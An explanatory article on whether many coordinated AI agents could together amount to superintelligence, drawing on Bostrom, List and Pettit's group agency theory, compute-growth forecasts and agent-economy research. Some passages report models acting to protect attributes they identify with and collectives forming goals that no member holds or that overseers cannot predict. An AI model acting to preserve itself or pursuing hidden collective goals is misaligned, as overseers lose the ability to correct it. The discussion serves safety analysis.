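# Superintelligence as an emergent property of many coordinated AI agents

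## What is collective superintelligence, and why might many AI agents add up to it?

Collective superintelligence is the superintelligence of a system made up of many intellects, none of which is superintelligent alone. The idea is that many AI systems, each perhaps no more capable than a person, could together do what no person or existing organisation can. Most writing about superintelligence instead describes a single machine that outthinks people at virtually everything.

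An AI agent here usually means a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text) with access to tools such as a code interpreter, a file system or a web browser. Given a goal, the agent picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies of it, called instances, as its computers can hold. The instances share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but differ in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far.

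Much of the information an agent has about its task is in its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the agent's instructions, the documents it has opened and the record of its earlier steps. A very large codebase will not fit, so one practical reason to use several agents is that each can read a part and pass on a page of findings. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists limited context windows among the bottlenecks that a group could get around by dividing the labour.

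Agents pass work to one another mostly as text. One agent sends another a message, leaves a file in a shared folder, or edits code that others will build on. Often an orchestrator, itself an agent, splits a goal into tasks, hands them out and combines the results. Agents can also trade, as when one offers a price for a task and others bid to do it. Any set of agents connected in these ways is a collective. A swarm is a large collective working on one goal, usually made up of copies of one or a few models.

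### Bostrom's definitions

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom's analogy is the difference between humans and other animals.
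- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any cognitive system that exists today.

The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom called the tasks that a form can handle by itself its direct reach. He thought the differences between forms would matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any form "could, over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others". Wilks (2019), who quotes this line in a Gresham College lecture, finds the conclusion odd, at least for a mind that is merely faster. If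 Bostrom is right, a collective of ordinary agents could matter even if its direct reach is narrow, because it might build a smarter machine.

Whether human organisations already qualify as superintelligent depends on the definition, and Bostrom has used more than one. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and expressly excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than one brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The 2014 definition allows a collective to count but compares it with the best present-day systems, which include companies and research fields, so these still fall short.

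AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closest to the collective form of superintelligence. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees will let it write an operating system in one minute. By contrast, the economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He asks people to think of it as a self-regulating system that includes all living things and their environment. Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for superintelligence. Someone who accepts Weyl's usage can still ask whether a collective of AI agents could far outdo the best groups of people, which is the question that matters here.

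### How high the bar is

"Vastly exceeds" is vague, so Genewein and colleagues put rough numbers on it. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. That group is as large as a whole specialised research field. With 30,000 experts, the system would have to do more than 300,000 expert-years of work within a year.

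The definition limits the human experts to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more. Without that limit, the standard would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case a large enough group of people could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem. The human group is also idealised, and stands for the best that people could hypothetically achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size. Outperforming a badly run organisation is therefore not enough for a collective of agents to qualify. Excelling in one field is not enough either, since the standard applies across virtually all tasks.

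Genewein and colleagues concede that this test would take too much time and too many people to run in practice. Evidence about real collectives comes from much smaller tasks.

They set the bar this high partly to avoid arguments about what is an individual and what is a group. A single ASI, in their usage, may consist of millions of instances. They then describe four pathways from AGI to ASI:

- **Scaling** means larger models, more data and more computing power. How far extra scale turns into extra capability is uncertain.
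- **Paradigm shifts** are new architectures or ways of learning, which nobody can forecast with any confidence.
- **Group agent formation** is the pathway on which superintelligence arises from the coordination of many AGI agents. The main uncertainty is that researchers understand the dynamics of such systems poorly.
- **Recursive improvement** means that AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, and so on. The process could accelerate sharply or peter out.

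The pathways can run in parallel and feed one another. More computing power, for example, pays for larger models and also for larger groups.

### What "emergent" means

A property is emergent, in the modest sense used here, if the whole has it and no part does. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Anyone who knew what each doctor could do and how the hospital directs its patients could predict this.

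Some philosophers use "emergent" in a stronger sense, only for properties that nobody could derive from the parts even in principle. The case for collective superintelligence does not require such properties. Machine-learning researchers use the word differently, for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in a single model as its training grows. Emergent abilities can also be planned. Genewein and colleagues include both collectives whose abilities come from an engineer's careful design and those whose abilities come from a market that no one designed.

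Emergence in the modest sense is easy to achieve, however. In another example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. No single therapist has that capacity, but it is only the sum of what each can do alone. Saying that a collective has an ability its members lack is therefore not very informative unless we know how much of that ability comes from the members working together.

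### The argument in steps

The case for expecting superintelligence from many agents has four steps:

1. Organised groups of people outdo individuals.
2. AI agents can do things as members of a group that people cannot: operators can copy them with their memories, run them faster and let them share experience directly.
3. Growth in computing turns into growth in the number of agents.
4. So even if individual agents stopped improving near human level, collectives of them could go on growing until they surpassed the largest human organisations.

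Human groups outperformed individuals in most of the experiments surveyed by AI Impacts, which describes its survey as incomplete. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups learned mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at completing vocabulary tests, limericks and crosswords, but not at making crosswords. In Gordon's 1924 study, the average of many people's guesses at a weight beat individual guesses, and larger groups did better. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 study of "twenty questions" puzzles, however, groups beat individuals but groups of four did no better than pairs.

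These results are weaker support than they look. In 1932, Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did. But a group can beat an individual by a wide margin without any benefit from cooperation. If one person has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four people working separately solves it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Shaw did also find signs that group members helped by catching one another's mistakes. On the two problems that no one solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually rejected them.

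The better evidence for large groups is everyday observation. No individual could design a smartphone from scratch or run a hospital alone. Groups can do these things largely because their members specialise and because teaching someone a method usually takes less effort than letting them rediscover it.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. AI systems take in and produce information faster; today's models can read several books in seconds. AI systems can also think faster, have far larger working memories, and move from one computer to another. Operators can copy them without loss, and the copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth.

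Copying is probably the most important advantage for a collective of AI agents. A firm that wants a second expert must find one or spend years training one. An operator can copy an agent along with its memory, so the new instance starts with everything the old one had learned. Genewein and colleagues imagine an agent that becomes a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated or replayed experience. Its operator starts as many copies as demand requires and halts them later without losing anything. Bostrom made a similar point in 2014, adding that copies might have goals well aligned with one another, which would help them avoid some of the conflicts in human organisations.

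Agents that are all the same model can share experience through more than messages. One agent's learning can reach the others as averaged gradient updates, the numerical corrections that training makes to a model's weights. This advantage is smaller in present systems because the weights generally stay fixed while the agents work, so members of a running collective mostly learn from one another by reading text. Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning how to act oneself.

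**From computing power to population.** The third step is multiplication. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Genewein and colleagues calculate its yearly growth from three factors: hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result.

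1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. If all of the growth goes into running more instances of a model whose ability stays the same, the population N after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × 10ᵗ

A laboratory that can run 1,000 instances today could then run 10,000 in a year and 100 million in five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate a faster rate, about 25-fold a year. They multiply the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability, about tenfold a year, by the growth in computing power available for running models, about 2.5-fold a year. In late 2022, for example, a certain level of performance on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), and less than three years later it cost about $0.04. Their figure also assumes that ability stays fixed and all the growth goes into running more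 instances. It depends heavily on the fall in prices, which is partly due to competition between sellers and not only to models needing less computing.

A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides a more recent, partial check on these forecasts. It estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate is based on chip sales and an index of how well chips run models, so it seems to leave out most of the gain from models that need less computing for the same work. If that gain is about threefold a year, the combined growth is about 14-fold a year, which is between the two forecasts.

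Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over five years:

| Yearly growth | What it assumes | 1,000 instances after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | Better hardware and algorithms, no growth in spending (Genewein and colleagues) | 1 million |
| 4.6× | Measured growth in capacity to run agents continues (Epoch AI) | 2.1 million |
| 5× | Conservative scenario, with slower gains in efficiency and computing power (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 3.1 million |
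| 10× | Trends of the past decade continue (Genewein and colleagues) | 100 million |
| 25× | Trends in running costs and computing power continue (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 9.8 billion |

Even in the slowest row, a department grows into a workforce larger than almost any company's. The real number of agents would be smaller, because developers would use some of the computing power for training, experiments and larger models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to prefer fewer but smarter agents where those would get more done.

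Genewein and colleagues argue that even if AI research stalls and no single agent ever gets much beyond human level, continued growth in effective compute would still make it possible to run millions of agents within a few years. They argue that these agents could divide up problems as people do in corporations and markets. If such groups become superhuman through size, computing power alone could lead from AGI to ASI.

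The population arithmetic counts workers but doesn't measure what they get done together. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves assume that a hundred times as many researchers would speed up research only about 30-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Greater numbers also may not be able to replace quality at all. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the main question is perhaps which tasks groups can become superhuman at by growing, rather than whether they can do so at all.

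### Three baselines

Judging whether a group achieves something as a collective requires choosing what to compare it with. Writers use three comparisons, and those who report that "the team did better" do not always say which one they mean.

The **best-member baseline** is what the strongest member achieves alone. The **sum-of-members baseline** is what the same agents achieve when they work separately and someone pools their results afterwards. The **equal-compute baseline** is what one agent achieves with as much computing power as the collective used.

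Take an invented example. Ten copies of a model face 100 hard programming problems, and automatic tests show whether a solution works.

- The best copy, working alone, solves 40.
- Ten copies work in isolation. The operator counts every problem that at least one of them solved, and gets 62.
- One copy receives ten times the usual computing power, which it spends on longer reasoning and repeated attempts. It solves 65.
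- Ten copies work as a team that shares notes and divides up the problems. The team solves 55.

The team solves 15 more problems than its best member, but seven fewer than the pooled total and ten fewer than the single agent with the same resources. This can easily happen because messages use computing power that could have gone into solutions, and one agent's wrong idea can spread through the shared notes to agents that would otherwise have tried something else.

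Synergy is performance above the sum-of-members baseline, the part of a result that interaction between the members explains. In the example, synergy is negative. The automatic tests there make pooling easy. Without a test, someone must choose among ten different answers, so the pooled result gets worse and a team can gain more from having its members criticise one another.

The equal-compute baseline tests whether the team was the best use of the money. We can expect a single agent to do well on it for a general reason. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a collective must split its task into parallel parts and spend resources on communication between them, while a comparably fast single mind doesn't have to do either. This suggests that the fast mind could do anything the collective can, at least as well. Groups do bring diverse knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also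 try varied approaches one after another. The single agent's advantage is smaller with current models, because its context window is limited and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, the returns from letting today's models think longer level off fairly quickly.

The bar for superintelligence is different from all three baselines. A billion human-level agents that never communicated might outproduce any human organisation on work that splits into independent pieces, without any synergy. The sum-of-members baseline is the relevant one for the claim that superintelligence would emerge from *coordination*, because coordination has to add something that the same agents would not have produced separately.

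How much a collective adds may depend on how it is organised. Genewein and colleagues describe three possible forms. In a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, the collective has its own beliefs, goals and actions. In an economy of agents, nobody is in charge, and prices and contracts coordinate members that each pursue their own goals. In a centrally steered collective, a single planner directs many agents, which may all be copies of one model.

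## When does a group of agents count as a single agent?

People often speak as if a group could be an agent with its own beliefs and goals. They say that a company wants to enter a new market, or that a court thinks a contract is valid. If a collective of AI agents could be an agent in this sense, knowing what each member believes and wants might not be enough to predict what the collective will do.

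The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of such groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). It starts from a definition of agency that applies equally to people, animals, machines and organisations. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), restates the definition as three conditions. An agent has:

- representational states, which encode how things are (its beliefs);
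- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its goals);
- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

The definition requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. A warehouse robot satisfies it if it records where the boxes are, has a target layout, and moves boxes until they match that layout. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit use a simple robot as their standard example, and that many AI systems seem to qualify.

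A group needs some organisation to meet the conditions for agency. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a random crowd of pedestrians is not an agent because it lacks the required integration. An expert panel or a court, by contrast, has a procedure for producing a joint judgement, such as a vote or a set way of deliberating. Acting together is not enough. In List's example of a strike, workers coordinate to bring about a joint result, but each worker still decides individually.

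### The discursive dilemma

It is surprisingly hard for a group to have beliefs that fit together, even when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three AI agents review software updates for a firm. The firm's rule is to release an update if and only if it fixes the fault (p) and breaks nothing else (q). All three agents accept the rule, and they vote as follows:

| | p: fixes the fault | q: breaks nothing else | p and q: release |
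|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

No agent has made a logical mistake, yet the majority holds that the update fixes the fault, that it breaks nothing else, and that it does not do both.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss the general version, the discursive dilemma, which can arise whenever a group forms a view on connected questions. They also give a more extreme case, in which three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the purchase, even though each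 claim has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not necessarily help. List and Pettit proved that a whole class of procedures has the same problem. They ask for three things from the group's judgements:

- Completeness: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
- Consistency: it never accepts both.
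- Deductive closure: it accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from others it has accepted.

They then place three conditions on the procedure that turns the members' judgements into the group's:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of individual judgements, provided that each member is rational in the three ways just listed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
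- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". No procedure can satisfy all three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

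The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters counts. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore get the same verdict. In the table above, p, q, and the negation of "p and q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", which implies p, even though it has not accepted p.

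Larger groups with an odd number of members face the same problem. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent to each of the three propositions, so the majorities don't change. In a group with an even number of members, a tie over "p and q" is enough to cause the problem, because the group must then give the proposition and its negation the same verdict.

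The theorem implies that no procedure of this kind can guarantee that a group will never contradict itself, though it does not imply that groups do so often. List and Pettit find universal domain and anonymity hard to object to, but they admit that systematicity is demanding.

### How groups escape, and what it costs them

Working organisations give up at least one of the requirements. List and Pettit describe several ways to do this, which would lead to different results for the software update:

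| Procedure | What the group gives up | What happens to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Systematicity | The firm releases it |
| Let one member decide | Anonymity | It depends on who decides: A releases it, B and C do not |
| Require more than two-thirds support for any judgement | Completeness | The group reaches no judgement on anything |
| Discuss until views line up well enough for majority voting to work | Universal domain | Someone must change their mind first |

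Voting on the premises works whenever the members can agree on which questions to treat as premises and those questions are logically independent. They may not agree, because some members may treat a question as a premise while others treat it as a conclusion.

A group that settles questions one at a time can use a version of the same method in which earlier decisions constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer, regardless of what most members would now prefer.

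In a sequential procedure, the order of the questions can change the outcome. If the three software agents vote first on p and then on q, the group accepts both and releases the update. If they vote on p and then on the release, the group accepts p and rejects the release. It must then conclude that the update breaks something, although two of the three agents believe it does not.

The group's view now differs from its members' views. With premise-based voting, the firm releases an update that only one agent in three would release, and the employees would buy a safety device that every one of them voted against buying. List calls the relation between the members' attitudes and the group's "holistic". The members' attitudes, taken together, still determine what the group believes through its procedure, but the group's belief on a given question need not match what most members, or any members,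 believe.

Someone overseeing a collective of AI agents can therefore mispredict what the collective will do if they only ask each agent whether it favours an action. They also need to know which questions the agents vote on, and in what order.

### Corporations, AI systems and automated corporations

List argues that corporations and AI systems are more alike than they seem, because both are agents that are not individual human beings. He suggests treating group agents as a special case of AI in which the "hardware" is social rather than electronic. Both take in information from many sources and have to keep their judgements consistent and revise them as the world changes. One difference is that corporations are made up of people, whereas people usually only design and launch AI systems.

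The parallel raises the question of who is responsible for harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have filled the gap, and that sophisticated AI systems might one day bear responsibility in a similar way.

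He also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that the first option is too demanding for present technology. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can fill the gap only if there are already independent grounds for holding groups responsible.

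An automated corporation would combine the two cases, since AI agents would make it up and people would only set it going. Genewein and colleagues give such corporations as their example of a group agent that AI agents might form. Take an imaginary firm of a hundred agents that sells accounting software. It could meet List and Pettit's conditions in the following way:

- Its beliefs are the customer records, forecasts and test results that all the agents rely on.
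- Its goals are the targets in its charter, which stay in place when the operator replaces individual agents.
- It acts by signing contracts, moving money and releasing software.

These parts must also work together. For example, a fall in the sales forecast has to lead to less spending. If the sales agents keep promising a feature that the engineering agents have ruled out, then on that point the firm is two agents with different beliefs. If one orchestrator makes every decision that matters, the firm's beliefs and goals are the orchestrator's, and calling the firm a group agent adds little.

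### Testing for agency from the outside

An observer often can't tell which records count as a group's beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging by behaviour instead, so that a system counts as an agent if we can usefully predict what it does by treating it as one. List regards successful prediction of this kind as good evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one.

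In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a mathematical test for when a group counts as a single agent. They start with a detailed model in which every member makes its own choices, then look for a simpler model in which the whole group is one rational decision-maker with one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model still gives the right predictions after an intervention, such as changing what the members want.

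Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems. One component, the critic, tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither has the reward itself as its goal. The researchers proved, for a simple one-step version, that the pair behaves as a single agent that maximises the reward. So a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has, even with only two parts and no voting.

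The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
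|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (citizens report how much they value each outcome, with payments that reward honesty) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median (the middle preference wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked by chance, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country behaves much like a single agent under the first two rules but not under the third. Each decision by a random dictator makes sense for the citizen who made it, but the next dictator may want something quite different. To count as a single agent, a group therefore needs both consistent judgements at each moment and goals stable enough to predict its behaviour. The result is small and comes from a deliberately simple simulation, and some of the error in the third row may reflect how hard it was to train a model for that rule.

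Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a theorem that can rule out collective agency. Roughly, if no member would change its strategy in response to changes elsewhere in the system, the group is an agent only in a trivial sense. It is trivial because we can correctly describe anything as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and doing so doesn't help us predict its behavior.

### Is talk of group agents only a metaphor?

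One objection is that talk of group agents is merely shorthand. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" would then mean that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. List replies that economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations model states the same way, because they can't explain the behavior of firms and states as well otherwise. If a good scientific theory needs to attribute a property to something, we have provisional grounds for believing that the thing really has that property, which is also why we accept gravity.

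Eliminativists deny that group agents exist and hold that we understand groups better by looking only at individuals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a rival to List's realism. On this rival view, collectives may have "aggregated" agency, in which the members' agency adds up, but never "conglomerated" agency, which would produce a further agent. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals came to align their intentions.

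Strategic voting gives the eliminativist a good argument. Suppose the software agents vote on the premises, and agent B wants to stop the release. B believes that the update fixes the fault, but if it votes "no" on that question too, p loses by two votes to one and the firm doesn't release the update. An observer who treats the group as an agent will conclude that it judged from the evidence that the update doesn't fix the fault. But p lost because B manipulated the vote, which we can see only by looking at the members.

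On List's view, a group whose members disagree deeply or struggle for power still counts as an agent as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour. This seems right, but it makes group agency depend on what else could explain the behaviour. AI agents may weaken List's argument, because an operator who keeps complete logs of every message can often explain a decision member by member, which is rarely possible for a human firm.

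Even then, treating the group as one agent may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. Jørgensen and colleagues note that working out a group's behaviour from all its members can take too much computation, or may require running the whole system. Someone who only wants predictions doesn't have to settle whether group agents really exist.

### Copies that agree about everything

Collectives of AI agents often consist of copies of one model, so it can be unclear how many agents there are to begin with. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could give one agent or seventeen depending on how alike the instances are. It warns that behaviour can be misleading, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

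The answer also depends on what counts as one individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's list of candidates, which includes the model, an instance running on particular hardware, and a "thread" of instances that handle a conversation in succession.

How the copies see themselves may also affect what they do. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that models act to protect whatever attribute they identify with. Several deployments can share an attribute, such as a set of weights or an objective. A model that identified with its objective might therefore accept the shutdown of one copy as long as others kept running.

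If the copies agree on everything, the discursive dilemma can't arise. Majority voting gives the group the same judgements as each copy, and these are consistent if the copy is. We can predict the group's judgements by asking any one member.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes three things people may mean when they say a group believes something. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think, as in an opinion poll. A common attitude is one that the members all hold and know that they all hold. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. Copies of an AI that agree have an aggregate attitude, and also a common attitude if they know they agree. But agreement alone doesn't give them a corporate attitude, just as a million people don't form an agent because they all believe it is raining.

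Perfect agreement among copies of an AI agent does not make them a group agent in any interesting sense. If the copies also pursue one goal and act as a unit, it is simpler to call them one agent running in many places.

However, copies rarely continue to agree completely once they start work, because they read different documents and get different results. One copy may have evidence for p and another evidence against q, and the dilemma returns even though their weights are identical. The collective may also come to rely on more knowledge than fits in any one copy's context window. It can then have beliefs that no copy holds, and its procedures for combining the copies' findings matter as much as such procedures do in a court.

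### Agency is not intelligence

Whether a group is an agent is a separate question from how intelligent it is. Agency depends on whether the group has beliefs and goals and acts on them, while intelligence depends on how well it performs across many tasks. According to *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024), psychologists generally treat intelligence as something that either individuals or groups can have.

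A committee can be an agent without being clever. Suppose three members vote on independent yes-or-no questions and each is right only 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The committee may have clear goals and act consistently on its judgements, yet it is right less often than any of its members. If each member were right 60% of the time, the same procedure would be right about 65% of the time. The committee is organised the same way in both cases, so it is equally an agent in both.

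A market is the standard example of a group that coordinates well without being a single agent. It can coordinate the work of millions of people better than any planner could, but it has no goal of its own and nobody makes decisions on its behalf.

Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence based only on performance, so a collective could meet it without being an agent. Agency matters more for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Checking each member's goals would not reveal the super-agent's goals, and the super-agent could do harm without being superintelligent.

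## Can an economy of agents be superintelligent with nobody in charge?

Because superintelligence is judged only by performance, a market could be superintelligent without being an agent. Millions of AI agents might buy and sell work among themselves and together far outdo the best groups of human experts, even though nobody planned the result.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for markets as a way of using knowledge in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises him as arguing that an economy's main problem is how to use knowledge that is spread among many people and that no central authority can collect. Prices solve this problem by passing on the part that other people need.

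Suppose a fire closes a data centre, which raises the price of computing time. An agent that is tidying old files postpones the job. An agent with a deadline pays the higher price, and an agent that controls idle machines offers them for rent. Computing time moves to the users who will pay most for it, and none of these agents has to know about the fire.

Hayek's argument applies to AI agents only to the extent that their knowledge is scattered. Agents can copy files and memories in seconds, so a central orchestrator could gather much knowledge that a human planner could not. But context windows limit how much one agent can take in, and agents that work for rival firms have reasons to keep information private. The argument also concerns knowledge that somebody already has. It explains how an economy can act on more knowledge than any member holds, but is much less useful for explaining how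 an economy would solve a problem that nobody in it understands.

### From AI services to patchwork AGI

In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many services instead of one mind. In his model, as *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single all-purpose agent.

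Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this idea into what they call patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They give the example of a financial report that a group of agents can produce even if no member could do it alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary.

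In this example an orchestrator is in charge, but the researchers think that patchwork AGI could also emerge without one, as agents find one another and buy the skills they lack. Shared communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make this easier. Patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of matching tasks to agents. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and patchwork AGI will emerge later.

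The economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for systems that send each task to the right one. That is a good reason to expect agent markets to grow, but a weaker reason to expect them to be smarter than the best single model, since a firm that uses a cheap specialised agent usually wants to save money. The other part of the argument, that single agents have gaps in their skills, weakens as models become more general.

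Patchwork AGI might also be hard to notice, because there is no single system to test. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. This test is the best-member baseline applied to many fields. A network could pass it and still fall far short of superintelligence.

### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the markets in which this trade might happen. It calls a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade a "sandbox economy", and classifies such economies by origin and permeability. Somebody may design the economy, or it may arise as people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside it affect the human economy and the reverse. A fully permeable economy that arose by itself would consist of AI agents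 taking part in the existing economy, and the researchers think the world is heading towards something like this.

Permeability matters because agents can trade faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to ordinary businesses if the agent and human economies were closely connected. A fully sealed agent economy would be safe but useless, because its products could never reach anyone.

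Sandbox economies also need a way to pay agents whose work the customer never sees. If a customer hires one agent, which relies on a second, which relies on a third, the payment has to be shared along the chain in proportion to what each agent contributed. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that such payments would lead agents to specialise, because each would earn most from the work it does best.

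The same researchers propose auctions for sharing scarce resources fairly, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on justice. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and users' agents would bid for computing power, data or priority. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. However, a more capable agent may get more for the same money.

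### How an economy of agents can solve a problem

Qi and colleagues built a small economy in which payments do travel back along the chain. All the agents are copies of one language model with different prompts. Each agent has a condition for waking up, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance of money. Work on a task goes as follows:

1. Every agent looks at the current state of the work and decides whether its wake-up condition applies.
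2. The agents that wake up enter an auction, and the highest bidder wins.
3. The winner takes one step, such as doing some algebra or searching for a document.
4. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. The winner of the first auction pays the "house", which is the system itself.
5. At the end of the task, the last agent to act collects a reward that depends on the outcome.

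In a hypothetical round, the three winners are a planner that bids 2, a solver that bids 5 and a checker that bids 7. A correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one earns nothing.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the solver | +3 | +3 |
| Solver | 5 to the planner | 7 from the checker | +2 | +2 |
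| Checker | 7 to the solver | 10 or nothing | +3 | −7 |

At first, only the checker loses money when the answer is wrong. Suppose the solver's work is so poor that only 40% of answers are right. The checker then earns 4 per task on average but pays 7, so it eventually goes bankrupt. Any replacement that keeps bidding more than 4 for the same work will also go bankrupt. Once bids fall to 4 or less, the solver, which still pays 5, loses money too. The losses therefore reach the agent that caused them, even though no one has examined the individual steps.

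Agents pay rent from time to time, so an agent that never wins also runs out of money. Between tasks, the system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones. Some are slightly altered versions of the richest agents, and others are failed agents with prompts amended to correct their mistakes. The system sets each new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the agent at least one trial.

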